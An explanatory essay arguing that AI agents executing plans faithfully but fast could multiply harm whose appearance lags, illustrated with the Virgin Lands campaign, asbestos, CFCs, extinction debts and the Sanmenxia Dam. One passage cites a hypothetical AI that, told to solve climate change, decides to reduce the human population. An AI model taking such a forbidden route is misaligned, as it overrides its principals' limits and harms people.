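# Fast execution by AI agents and the slow appearance of harm from plans

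## What is the worry about fast execution and slow harm?

Large plans for land, water, cities or public services sometimes do damage that nobody can see until years after the work ends. In 1954 the Soviet government launched the Virgin Lands Campaign and began ploughing dry grassland in northern Kazakhstan and neighbouring parts of Russia to grow wheat. Tractors ploughed most of it within a few seasons, and the 1956 harvest was the largest in Soviet history up to then. By the early 1960s, as Siegelbaum recounts in *Virgin Lands Campaign*, the wind was carrying away millions of tons of soil.

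Much of what slows a large plan down is office work, such as surveys, permits, contracts, orders and schedules. Suppose AI systems take over most of that work, and a plan that used to need ten years now needs one. Soil still dries out and blows away at the same pace as before. The question is how the total damage changes when a plan is carried out faster but harm takes just as long to appear and to stop the plan.

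An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, on someone's instructions. The principal is the person or body that gives those instructions, such as a ministry, a company or a mayor. Faithful execution means doing what the principal asked, as asked, even when the plan is mistaken. The word "principal" comes from an economic theory of delegation. As Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) explain in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, problems arise in that theory because the principal and the agent have different incentives and information. The worry about fast execution and slow harm arises even without those differences, when the agent has no aims of its own and hides nothing.

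### The lags

Five quantities describe the timing of a plan and its harm:

- Rollout time (T) runs from the start of a plan's implementation to its full extent.
- Manifestation lag (M) runs from an action until anyone could observe its damage at all.
- Recognition lag (D) runs from that point until someone notices the damage and traces it to its cause.
- Response lag (R) runs from recognition until the principal halts or changes the plan.
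- Stopping lag (S) is the sum M + D + R, the whole time from an action to a halt prompted by its damage.

Suppose a landlord owns 60 flats and wants a new kind of pipe joint in all of them. One plumber fits one flat a week, so T is 60 weeks. The joint has a poor seal, which starts to drip behind the wall 20 weeks after fitting (M). Another 6 weeks pass before a tenant sees a stain and somebody opens the wall and blames the joint (D). The landlord takes 4 more weeks to cancel the remaining work (R). S is therefore 30 weeks, and the work stops after 30 of the 60 flats have been fitted.

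Now the landlord hires a crew that fits six flats a week. T falls to 10 weeks, and the crew finishes the last flat ten weeks before the first seal drips. The joint is no worse and the tenants are just as alert, but twice as many flats have bad joints. Closer inspection could shorten D and a quicker landlord could shorten R, but M depends on the rubber.

### Why obedience does not help

The crew in this example did its job well, but a bad plan does more harm when people carry it out well. The Soviet crews sowed more land in their first season than the planners had asked for. The mistake was in the plan, which put wheat on dry, windy land without measures to hold the soil in place.

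In the best-known study of such plans, *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott asks why so many well-meant schemes ended badly, among them Soviet collectivisation, China's Great Leap Forward and the forced movement of Tanzanian farmers into planned villages. He calls the outlook behind them high modernism, a confidence in redesigning society or nature on a large scale from a central plan. He treats it as a faith whose followers claimed the authority of science without the doubt that goes with scientific practice.

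In Scott's account, high modernism is one of four elements that a full disaster requires. The state must have simplified society into maps, registers and standard categories that officials can read and rearrange. It must also hold the high-modernist ideology, have the authoritarian power to force its designs through, and face a civil society too weak to resist. Where planners had to bargain with organised citizens, the same ideas could lead to useful reform. In the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, Scott calls working representative institutions by far the most important barrier to the extreme schemes.

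That chapter also argues that high modernists looked almost wholly to the future. Because they took that future to be known, they hardly discounted its benefits for uncertainty, so sacrifices in the present looked worth making. A principal who reasons this way can see early damage and treat it as a necessary sacrifice for progress, which lengthens both D and R.

Scott argues that the schemes failed because any plan leaves out much of the working order it replaces. His example is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers follow every written rule exactly and production nearly stops, because it had always depended on habits and improvisations that nobody wrote down.

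Several writers have applied this account to computing. In the Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier argue that software makes the same simplifications that Scott documented, but now faster and everywhere. In *High Modernism made our world*, an essay written just after Scott's death in 2024, the political scientist Henry Farrell sees a close resemblance between planners of the 1960s and Silicon Valley founders who expect algorithms to produce a more harmonious world.

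*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that democracies and autocracies both depend on human involvement at every level, and that this dependence is most of what keeps states aligned with the people they govern. Obedient AI agents would weaken that dependence by replacing the people who carry out orders. This makes Scott's cases relevant, since they are about the closest thing available to a record of central plans that met little effective resistance.

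Scott's cases are a limited precedent. He chose them because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often large plans go wrong. He says he is not arguing against all planning, and he thinks central direction by experts can be the best way to control epidemics or floods, or to build aircraft. Even Soviet collective farms did reasonably well with wheat and rye, though they did badly with fruit and vegetables, which need constant skilled attention.

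It is also unclear how closely an AI agent resembles a rule-bound executor. Farrell leaves open whether language models, which are neither rulebooks nor practical experience, will ease or worsen the problems Scott described. Chan and colleagues count "underspecification", the ability to reach a goal without detailed instructions on how, among the marks of an agentic system. Such an agent would fill the gaps in a plan rather than bring production to a halt by following the rules. This is plausibly worse, since a poor plan would run smoothly for longer and one of the earliest signs of trouble would disappear.

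### Where the comparison may fail on time

Scott writes mainly about knowledge and power, and the organisations in his book were made of people, who usually need months or years to turn an order into finished work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which builds on Herbert Simon's theory of how organisations decide, lists meetings, memos and hierarchical review among the things that use up an administration's resources and cause delays. Some of this activity only slows work down, but some of it is checking. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) gives public bureaucracies the purposes of carrying out legislation and of stewardship, which means maintaining long-term stability for the public and the government.

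Delay, whatever its source, gave accidental protection. While an order was still reaching the last sites, problems could appear at the first ones in time to spare the rest. In the landlord's case, the plumber's slow pace saved 30 flats. If AI agents remove the delay, they also remove this protection, in well-run democracies as much as in the authoritarian states of Scott's book, so his cases may understate this risk.

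The slowness of human execution was never a dependable protection against harmful plans. Prishchepov, Petrick and colleagues (2015), in *Sixty years of the Virgin Lands Campaign in Russia and Kazakhstan*, call the campaign the most rapid large-scale expansion of land use, and it relied on human labour throughout. Tanzania's villagization campaign moved at least five million people between 1973 and 1976. Long before AI, a determined government could carry out a plan before evidence of its harm arrived. Faster execution would make this possible with less determination.

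Few governments see administrative delay as worth preserving. The Washington Examiner commentary *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that the US budget office told every federal agency in April 2025 to speed up its use of AI, and that a year later the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses, about half of them in operation or on trial. This suggests that agencies are under pressure to work faster, though the count doesn't show how many of the uses carry out plans rather than draft letters or sort files.

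### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the general problem of learning about harm too late. His best-known sentence, reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), says that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is plain, change has become costly and slow. Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) sets out the reasoning. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. By the time they know, they can no longer change it, because that would mean also changing the other technologies that have developed around it. Collingridge's example is the car, which was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the smog or the leaded petrol,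 and very hard to change decades later, when everyone could see the effects.

"Early" and "late" do two jobs in this argument. Knowledge of slow harm comes mostly with the passing of years. The difficulty of change comes mostly with spread, as more sites, people and other systems come to depend on the thing. For the car, years and spread went together, so Collingridge had little reason to separate them. Fast execution pulls them apart. A plan can be late in spread and still early in years, which is the worst position on both counts: hard to reverse, with the evidence not yet in. (Some knowledge does come from spread itself, because wide use turns up problems that a small trial would miss. This is the main reason for thinking that speed might help.)

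Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, and the mistake does little harm. In the terms above, M and D are both short for such a decision, and it reaches few sites before people learn whether it was a mistake.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and someone who can predict nothing about the technology cannot tell how much to spend on this. He also thinks complete ignorance is rare. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908. The second objection seems right, and it applies to the steppe. The American dust bowl of the 1930s had already shown what wind does to ploughed dry grassland, so Soviet planners had evidence to predict from. Somebody could often have predicted slow harm, even though the evidence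 that settles the argument arrives late.

In 2023, when AutoGPT (a program that chained together calls to a language model to pursue a goal) was a recent example of an agent, Chan and colleagues put systemic and delayed harms first in their list of harms to expect from more agentic systems. They define a delayed harm as one "whose cause has a non-immediate impact", and they stress that it can build up from decisions that each look trivial. Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped to raise housing costs across the United States. They also count long-term planning and directness of impact, meaning action without a human in between, as marks of agency. They worry that these harms are hard to analyse and repair, but they do not compare the speed of the rollout with the length of the delay, which is the comparison that matters here.

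### Two neighbouring questions

Discussions of obedient AI often confuse this worry with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue something other than what people want. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), for example, warns that the real danger is AI that does exactly what people ask, but its example is a system that is ordered to solve climate change and decides to reduce the human population. The instruction was loose and the system took a route its principal would have forbidden, so the remedy is a better instruction or a better-aligned system. In the Virgin Lands campaign, by contrast, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked for ploughed steppe and got it by the means he had chosen.

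Perhaps Khrushchev really wanted a lasting supply of grain, and a well-aligned agent might have warned him that the soil was at risk. The outcome would still have depended on how he responded.

Whether leaders listen to warnings is also a separate question. Khrushchev received warnings about his plan, including from his rival Georgy Malenkov, who called it an opportunistic adventure and wanted to plough a smaller area while raising yields on existing farmland. Malenkov lost, and the party later expelled him. Prishchepov and colleagues judge that his plan would probably have been better. Leaders who will not listen start bad plans and lengthen R, and faster execution increases the harm from both.

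The timing problem remains even with a leader who listens perfectly. If the landlord's R is zero, so that he cancels the work the moment he hears about the joint, S drops from 30 weeks to 26. He then saves four more flats with the slow plumber but none with the fast crew, because the crew finished sixteen weeks earlier.

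## Why does the damage from a plan appear late?

In the landlord's flats, 20 of the 30 weeks between a bad joint and the halt passed before anything dripped. In real plans, the share of the delay that passes before damage appears varies widely. Some damage takes decades to form and is then accepted by almost everyone within a few years, while other damage shows early and people dispute or ignore it for a century. A faster office can shorten the dispute, but not the time a cancer takes to grow.

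### A vocabulary for lags

Environmental researchers often describe harm as a chain of five links, known as DPSIR. A social or economic driver, such as growing demand for grain, leads to a pressure on nature, such as ploughing. The pressure changes the state of the soil, the new state has an impact (poor harvests, dust storms), and society responds. *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025) uses a temporal version, tDPSIR, which adds the time that passes between the links.

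| Lag in tDPSIR | Runs from | Runs to | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver lag | Driver | Pressure | Planning and rollout |
| Initial ecosystem lag | Start of the pressure | Observed impact | M, and sometimes part of D |
| Response lag | Impact | Response | D and most of R |
| Implementation lag | Response | Change in any other link | End of R, until the pressure stops |
| Feedback ecosystem lag | Reduced pressure | Better state and impact | Recovery lag, the time damage takes to heal |

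The match is inexact in two ways. The initial ecosystem lag ends when somebody observes an impact, whereas M ends when somebody could have observed it, which may be decades earlier. The response lag also combines finding the cause with deciding to act. D and R separate these, which is useful here because a scientist usually finds the cause and a minister usually decides whether to act. Faster execution mainly shortens the driver lag, so the pressure begins sooner but the initial ecosystem lag is as long as before.

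Hocherman and colleagues used this scheme to sort earlier research. In October 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for works that mention delays or time lags together with sustainability transitions, social-ecological systems or environmental policy. They dropped 286 works as irrelevant, left the analysis of implementation lags for later, read 71 works in full and followed citations until they had 101. Over 40% of these concern climate change. By their count, 76 publications deal with slow government responses (response lags) and only 32 with slow changes in nature (ecosystem lags). Because they chose works that discuss lags, the collection can't show how common long lags are, but it is better evidence on how lags arise.

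They conclude that a long ecosystem lag tends to lengthen the response lag, because it obscures the link between cause and effect and leaves room for doubt. A long lag also makes the harm look smaller, because standard cost–benefit analysis discounts future costs. At 5% a year, a loss of 100 that arrives in 40 years counts as about 14 today. So in the sum S = M + D + R, a plan with a large M will probably have a large D and R as well.

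### Stocks that run down slowly

Humus is the decayed plant matter that holds water and nutrients in soil. Repeated ploughing can use it up faster than crops replace it, yet the harvest may hardly change while plenty is left. Suppose a field loses a fraction r of its humus each year, and harvests hold up until only a fraction f remains. Then

M = ln(f) / ln(1 − r).

For illustration, with a loss of 2% a year and a threshold of 60%, M is about 25 years. Farmers would see 25 normal harvests, and each would look like evidence that the method works. Ploughing ten times as many fields changes neither the rate of loss nor the threshold, so the first bad harvest comes no sooner, but ten times as many fields are approaching one.

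Hocherman and colleagues cite a computer model of the 1995 famine in North Korea, in which food yields on collective farms collapse 35 years after the changes in land use that degraded the soil. The model makes a lag of several decades plausible, but the exact number deserves little weight because the famine also had political and economic causes that are hard to separate from the state of the land.

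Stocks can also fill up, as when silt collects in a reservoir or fertiliser moves through the ground towards a lake, which may take several years to several decades. One action can have several manifestation lags. According to models, carbon dioxide raises the temperature about a decade after its release, while the seas keep rising for centuries or millennia. A principal who waits for damage to appear may see only the earliest part of it.

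### Damage that needs a trigger

Bare soil can stay in place for years until a drought dries it and a strong wind lifts it, so M depends on luck. If each year has a one-in-ten chance of a bad enough season, the average wait is ten years. A five-year trial then has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of ending without such a season, and a ten-year trial has a 35% chance. In the Virgin Lands, the record harvest came several years before the worst erosion.

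Triggers also weaken the protection that a slow rollout gives. The landlord's first flat could serve as a warning for the sixtieth, because each joint began to leak 20 weeks after the plumber fitted it. But a drought hits the first year's fields and the fifth year's fields in the same spring, so there may be no early damage in the older fields to learn from. A slow rollout still helps, but only because less land is bare when the drought comes.

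### Diseases with a long latency

Builders and manufacturers valued asbestos, a fibrous mineral, as insulation. Breathing its dust can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is usually fatal within about a year. A few months of exposure can be enough to cause mesothelioma. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, puts the average time from first exposure to the disease at about 40 years.

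Later studies also found latencies of several decades. *Prognosis and prognostic factors of patients with mesothelioma* reports a median of 49 years among 1,353 Dutch patients, with a range of 19 to 78. *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics* reports a mean of 33.7 years for South Korean cases. Part of this gap may arise because a register contains only people who are already ill, so a country where most exposure is recent will show shorter latencies, regardless of how long the disease would take to appear if everyone exposed were followed for life.

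In the usual models, the risk of mesothelioma is proportional to total exposure multiplied by the third or fourth power of the time since exposure began. For the same total exposure, the risk is therefore 8 to 16 times as high after 40 years as after 20. According to *The Significance of Short Latency in Mesothelioma for Attribution of Causation*, the risk for most people does not rise in the first ten years, so even perfect health checks at a new asbestos factory would have found almost no mesothelioma in its first decade. Gee and Greenberg show that mesothelioma in Britain was estimated to peak some 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did.

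### Harm to the next generation

Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* with German scientific forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony cleared mixed woodland and planted even rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, that were easy to count, manage and fell. In Scott's account, the first crop grew very well because it drew on soil that the old, varied forest had built up, and the decline became clear only with the second planting, about a century after the scheme began. An inspector who came after 50 years would have had good reason to recommend the method.

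Wild species can also die out long after their habitat is damaged. An extinction debt is the future loss of species that past habitat damage has already made inevitable. For example, a long-lived plant may survive for decades in a patch of meadow too small to support a population indefinitely.

Krauss, Bommarco and colleagues looked for such debts in 147 remnants of old grassland in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Spain and Sweden (*Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels*, 2010). They counted plants and butterflies and measured the grassland on recent aerial photographs and on older ones, mostly taken 36 to 49 years earlier. If the older measurements predict today's species better than the recent ones do, the species have not yet adjusted to the loss. They fitted 15 statistical models and scored each measurement from 0 to 1 by how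 strongly the data supported the models that included it. For plants that specialise in grassland, the past size of the patch scored 0.97 and its present size 0.54. For specialist butterflies, the past size scored 0.31 and the present size almost 1.

The butterflies had apparently already suffered most of their losses, while the plants' losses were still to come. Krauss and colleagues link this difference to lifespan and suggest using short-lived species as early warning signs. The evidence comes from pooling data from the five countries. When each country was analyzed separately, only the German sites showed even a weak sign of an extinction debt, so a national agency using only its own data would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

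Liao, Peng and Chen (2022), in *Half-millennium evidence suggests that extinction debts of global vertebrates started...*, applied the same idea to over 16,000 species of forest-dwelling mammals, reptiles and amphibians. They compared where the animals live now with reconstructed forest cover for every year from 1500 to 1992. Current ranges matched forest maps from before the mid-nineteenth century consistently well, but matched later maps less well. They interpret this as the start of an extinction debt whose losses take dozens to hundreds of years to occur in full. This evidence is weaker because they had no past species counts, the old forest maps were produced by models, and tropical broadleaf forests showed no clear debt.

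### From visible damage to a known cause

Even when damage can be observed, someone has to notice it and connect it with its cause, and then word has to reach someone who can stop the plan. For *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the best-known collection of histories of such delays, the European Environment Agency asked specialists to date the first credible warning of each hazard and trace what people did about it. Two of the hazards are useful to compare: asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

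| | Asbestos | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the industry | 1879 | 1930s |
| First credible warning | 1898 | 1974 |
| First legal limits | 1931 (British dust rules) | 1975 (Oregon's ban in aerosol sprays) |
| Effective action | 1999 (British ban in force) | 1987 (Montreal Protocol) |
| Years from warning to effective action | 101 | 13 |

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned that asbestos had injured workers' lungs and described the sharp, glass-like particles that a medical inspector had seen under the microscope. According to Gee and Greenberg, officials ignored her warning, though nobody had refuted it. In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked the claim. A proper survey, not done until 1930, found asbestosis in 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the job and in none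 with less than four. Britain introduced dust rules within a year, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions in the next 37 years.

This makes it hard to say when D ended. Deane had recognised the damage by 1898 and the government by about 1930, but most experts did not accept asbestos as the cause of mesothelioma until 1964. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes ignorance throughout society from "institutional ignorance", where somebody has the information but the people who decide do not. Ignorance of asbestosis in 1900 was institutional, and better communication could have ended that ignorance.

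Other obstacles were harder to remove. Tuberculosis and pneumonia complicated the diagnosis of asbestosis, and smoking later made the link with lung cancer much harder to prove. Workers pointed to the healthy pensioners at the factory's annual party, but those who had died young were missing from it. Gee and Greenberg also describe a trap they call the "latency lacuna". Factories kept reducing their dust, so when evidence about earlier conditions arrived, the industry could answer that conditions had since improved. Nobody could test that claim for another 20 to 40 years, and by then conditions had changed again. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* (2013) makes the same point about technology in general. If a plan's methods change every year, its defenders can say each year that the evidence of harm concerns methods no longer in use.

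Most of the delay with CFCs came before the warning. For four decades the gases seemed harmless because they react with so little near the ground. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could break down the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. According to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, Oregon banned CFCs in sprays in June 1975. A month later the US Consumer Product Safety Commission found the evidence of harm insufficient, and in 1976 the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, while researching something else. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

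CFCs are an unusually quick case. According to United Nations figures in Hocherman and colleagues, 55 to 58 years passed between the first scientific publication and global action for mercury, the pesticide DDT and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs. For acid rain in North America, 27 years passed between discovery and the decisive law. By one Dutch estimate, made for Greenpeace, banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

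These histories don't give a typical value for D or R. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that most of the cases in its two volumes are hazards that nobody prevented despite warnings, so harms that people caught quickly would not have been included.

### Young workers and AI

Economic harm can be even harder to trace, because a firm that stops hiring beginners causes no physical damage. Chatbots came into mass use from late 2022, but nearly four years later, three studies of young people's jobs had different results.

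*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford University, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

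All three results could be accurate, since they concern different countries and count different things. The cause is in dispute. Interest rates, trade and the end of a boom also affect hiring, and the Canadian comparison is a reason to suspect that something other than AI affected it there. Perhaps M is already over and only D is still running. Perhaps AI has done young workers little harm, or has harmed them only in some countries. Layoff counts leave out people who were never hired, so the most direct record of the damage does not exist.

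To separate the effects of AI from other causes, economists need to study workers or firms that AI has not reached. Some remain for years if the rollout is slow and uneven, but few are left for comparison when nearly every employer adopts a tool at about the same time, so a fast rollout may lengthen D.

### Which lags can faster work shorten?

Physical and biological processes set nearly all of the delay before a plan's damage appears. Some damage shows only in a drought, in the second crop of spruce, or forty years after a worker breathed in asbestos, and no ministry can make those come sooner. Better instruments can reveal damage earlier, and so can monitoring a well-chosen substitute for the thing at risk, such as butterflies in place of plants. But both can only detect a change that has already begun.

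R is at the other end, because much of the time people spend negotiating, drafting, voting and appealing depends on how institutions work. Hocherman and colleagues note that the European Union needed six years to prepare its marine strategy directive and that the Baltic Sea Action Plan took seven. Faster workers could shorten the time spent on paperwork, but some of the delay comes from opposition by people who profit from the plan, which quicker drafting does not remove. According to the preface to the first *Late lessons* volume, a lack of political will mattered even more in the volume's cases than a lack of trusted information.

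The delay before damage appears, D, includes both the time harm takes to occur and the time people take to notice it. Asbestos research in the 1960s shows both. In the United States, Irving Selikoff followed insulation workers, whose excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years. Faster analysis could not have produced that result sooner, because the cancers had not happened yet. In London, Molly Newhouse searched hospital pathology records going back to 1917 and found 76 cases of mesothelioma, over half of them in people who had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. Many of those files had been in the hospital for years, so a faster reader could have found the pattern sooner.

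The two chronologies divide differently as well. Of the 120 years between the first asbestos mine and the British ban, 101 came after Deane's warning, and institutions could have saved most of them, at least for asbestosis. With CFCs about four decades came before the warning and 13 years after it, so even an instant response in 1974 would have left most of the delay in place. (Not all of those four decades were chemistry, since somebody could have asked earlier where such stable gases end up.)

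Damage can never prompt a halt sooner than M, but a prediction can. Oregon's ban came ten years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Hocherman and colleagues favour responding to the pressure rather than waiting for the impact. The European Union's chemicals law does this by requiring companies to supply safety information before they sell a substance. The approach works best when someone already knows which harm to look for, and before 1974 nobody had thought an ozone hole was possible.

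## How far had past schemes spread when the damage showed?

A slow rollout prevents some of the harm only if part of the plan is still unfinished when the damage appears. In several well-known cases, very little was left to do. Soviet crews had ploughed about 90% of the Virgin Lands before the great dust storms of the early 1960s. Engineers had finished the Sanmenxia Dam, on China's Yellow River, before it trapped any silt. Farmers on the American Great Plains ploughed over several decades, but they had done most of it by the time the drought of the 1930s came.

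### Two seasons of ploughing

In February 1954 Khrushchev announced a plan for up to 30 million hectares of new cropland, and later raised the figure to 40 million. The campaign had reached about 43 million hectares by 1964. The areas in this table come from Prishchepov and colleagues, and the shares are calculated from those areas.

| Year | Newly ploughed (million ha) | Running total | Share of final area | Weather and harvest |
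|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 11 | 11 | 26% | Good harvest |
| 1955 | 19 | 30 | 70% | Drought |
| 1956 | 5.6 | 35.6 | 83% | Record harvest |
| 1957 | 3 | 38.6 | 90% | Drought |
| 1958–64 | about 4 | about 43 | 100% | Mixed, then severe drought in 1963 |

The campaign nominally lasted ten years, but the crews did 70% of the ploughing in the first two. Siegelbaum splits those two years differently, with 19 million hectares in 1954 and 14 million in 1955. The two counts differ widely for 1954, but their totals by the end of 1955 are close (30 and 33 million hectares), and the later date matters more here.

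Crews also ploughed land much faster than farms sowed and harvested it. In 1954 crews ploughed 11 million hectares but farms sowed only 3.6 million, and some of the grain rotted on the stalk because there were too few machines to harvest it. By the end of 1955 the totals were 30 million hectares ploughed and 20 million sown. Ploughing exposes soil to the wind even if no grain is sown or harvested, so the risk was growing faster than the benefit. Something similar could happen in any plan where one step becomes much faster than the steps that should follow it.

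Surveyors also fell behind the ploughing. *Environmental Consequences of Virgin Land Development in Kazakhstan* (Mazhitova, Isakhan and Bektursyn, 2021) describes how surveyors chose land in 1954–56 from coarse maps and under tight deadlines. Half of the main virgin-land region had no detailed maps until 1961–62, and by then farms had ploughed large areas of unsuitable land. Of 25 million hectares ploughed, about 8 million were sandy or salty soils that could not yield well or stay in use for long. A slower start would have helped even if no damage had appeared, because surveyors could have mapped the land in detail before farms ploughed it.

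### When the soil began to blow

Historians date the first serious dust storms differently, but about 90% of the ploughing came before any of the years they give. Watkins, in *Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev*, names 1960 and 1962 as the worst years and says the public became aware of the problem then. Rowe (2011), in *Turning the Soviet Union into Iowa*, describes storms in 1963 that hid the sun for days and in places stripped the land nearly to bedrock.

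Smaller damage began much earlier. *Activities of the All-Union Research Institute of Grain Farming* (Mussagaliyeva and Mussabekova, 2020) draws on the archives of the institute, which the government founded on the steppe in 1956. The institute's director, Alexander Baraev, reported that wind erosion started on the light soils of the Pavlodar region, in north-eastern Kazakhstan, in the first year of large-scale ploughing. On heavier soils it became a serious problem only in the early 1960s, after cultivation had broken down the soil's natural structure. The plan's manifestation lag was therefore less than a year in some places and six years or more in others.

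Pavlodar could have served as a warning for the rest. Between 1955 and 1960, wind damaged an average of 187,500 hectares of crops there each year. Erosion affected more than 700,000 hectares of the region's ploughland in 1961, about 1.5 million in the spring of 1962 and 2 million in 1963, over half of its arable land. The early figure covers damaged crops and the later ones cover all affected land, so the growth was less steep than it looks. According to Mazhitova and colleagues, grain yields fell from about a tonne per hectare in 1958 to less than a fifth of that in 1963. Drought as well as erosion contributed to this fall.

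The warning was useful for only a short time. A principal who heard about Pavlodar after the 1954 season and stopped at once would have halted the campaign at 26% of its final area. Stopping a year later would have halted it at 70%. The first national conference on wind erosion met in February 1958, four years after Khrushchev's announcement. That was fast compared with the asbestos case, but crews had already ploughed nine-tenths of the land.

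The conference didn't lead to a halt either. New ploughing had almost stopped in 1957, but Prishchepov and colleagues attribute this to drought and to the huge area that farms had ploughed but not yet sown, and they don't list erosion as a reason. The campaign slowed because it had met its target and farms could not keep up with the land already ploughed.

Pressure on the soil still continued to rise. Rowe reports that the share of arable land left fallow (unsown for a season to recover) fell from 18.9% in 1954 to 2.8% in 1963, because officials in Moscow regarded fallow as waste. In 1961, when little suitable new land was left that could be ploughed quickly, Khrushchev called for crops on fallow and grassland instead. Specialists recommended ploughs that cut the soil without turning it over, but Watkins writes that officials largely ignored this advice because it required factories to make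 new equipment. A count of hectares therefore understates how far the plan went in those years, because farmers were also working the same fields harder.

Khrushchev conceded part of the argument in December 1963, when he told the Central Committee that the money would have done more good spent on fertiliser for existing farmland. His successors removed him ten months later, expanded fallow and did more to protect the soil. Rowe dates the end of new ploughing to this change of government, seven years later than Prishchepov and colleagues do. But Prishchepov and colleagues also find that farms ploughed more marginal land under Leonid Brezhnev and that the cultivated area did not peak until 1975–80. By then, hundreds of thousands of people had moved to the steppe, and the state had built thousands of settlements for them, with schools and hospitals. Measured from the first ploughing to a halt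 prompted by damage, the stopping lag was at least ten years.

Estimates of the eroded area vary widely, mostly because people counted different things. Mazhitova and colleagues write that erosion devastated almost one million hectares in northern Kazakhstan and affected more than half of the region's arable land to some degree. Prishchepov and colleagues put the wind-damaged area at about 7 million of 40 million hectares. Larsen, writing on the environmental news site Grist, says wind erosion had degraded nearly half of the newly planted land by 1965. Perhaps a fifth of the land suffered lasting harm and about half suffered some, but this is a rough estimate from figures that weren't meant to be combined.

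### Good harvests before dust storms

The campaign's benefits arrived within months. In 1954 the Soviet Union harvested an additional 14.7 million tonnes of grain, and Prishchepov and colleagues write that this success encouraged it to plough much more land in 1955.

In 1955 Kazakhstan had only a tenth of its normal rainfall, by Watkins's account, and the harvest from the new lands fell by 38% although the ploughed area had doubled. Many volunteers went home. Criticism of Khrushchev grew, and Rowe judges that his position was becoming precarious. But the planners had assumed only two or three good harvests in every five years, so one bad harvest did not contradict the plan.

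The rain returned in 1956, and the new lands produced 64 million tonnes of grain, which Siegelbaum observes seemed to vindicate the gamble. In Rowe's account, this harvest sealed the downfall of Malenkov and his ally Vyacheslav Molotov. Khrushchev therefore had his strongest evidence for the plan after two years, and he used it to remove its doubters several years before the strongest evidence against it arrived.

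This order of events was only partly luck. Rowe attributes the 1956 crop as much to the soil's unused fertility as to the rain. Grassland had built up that fertility over a very long time, and the first crops drew on it, just as the first spruce plantations in Germany had drawn on the old forest's soil. Part of the record harvest therefore came from depleting the soil, which was an early stage of the damage, though the accounts recorded it as income.

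Fast ploughing strengthened this effect. When farms bring new land into use gradually, some fields are giving their first rich crops while others are already in decline, so the average harvest gives a fairly accurate picture. When nearly all the fields are new at once, they do well together, and there are few older fields to compare them with. The national harvest then looks best around the time the government is deciding whether to continue.

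Benefits don't always come first, though. At Sanmenxia the damage arrived before almost any of the electricity did.

### A dam that silted up in eighteen months

Before the dam at Sanmenxia was built, the Yellow River carried about 1.6 billion tonnes of silt past the site each year. The plan was to trap this silt in a reservoir so that clear water would flow downstream and the river bed there would stop rising. *A Lamentation for the Yellow River* (Shang 1998) reports that Soviet designers expected their first version of the reservoir to last 25 to 30 years before it filled. Chinese planners hoped that tree planting and other soil conservation upstream would halve the silt by 1967 and eventually eliminate it. The Soviet experts thought a cut of 20% by 1967 more likely. Both sides therefore knew about the damage in advance and expected to have decades to deal with it.

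Construction of the dam began in April 1957. Workers blocked the river by the end of 1958, and the reservoir started to store water in September 1960. Wu, Wang and Xia (2007), in *Case Study*, use the water level at a fixed rate of flow to estimate the height of the uneven river bed at Tongguan, a narrow point 113.5 kilometres upstream. By March 1962, only eighteen months after storage began, that water level had risen by 4.5 metres. Silt was building up along the Wei River, a tributary, towards the city of Xi'an, and as many as a million more people might have had to move.

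The operators reacted quickly. In March 1962 they switched from storing water all year to holding back only floods. The first turbine had started running a month earlier, but the lower water level soon made it useless, so engineers moved it to another power station.

All three parts of the stopping lag were short in this case. The silt settled immediately, engineers were measuring it, and the operators changed course within a year and a half. This was an excellent response compared with those to asbestos or the steppe. But it came after the whole dam had been built, because a dam traps no silt until it is closed. Construction took three years and produced no evidence about silting, and it would have produced none if it had taken thirty. When a plan consists of one large object, the pace of building doesn't affect what people can learn from its damage.

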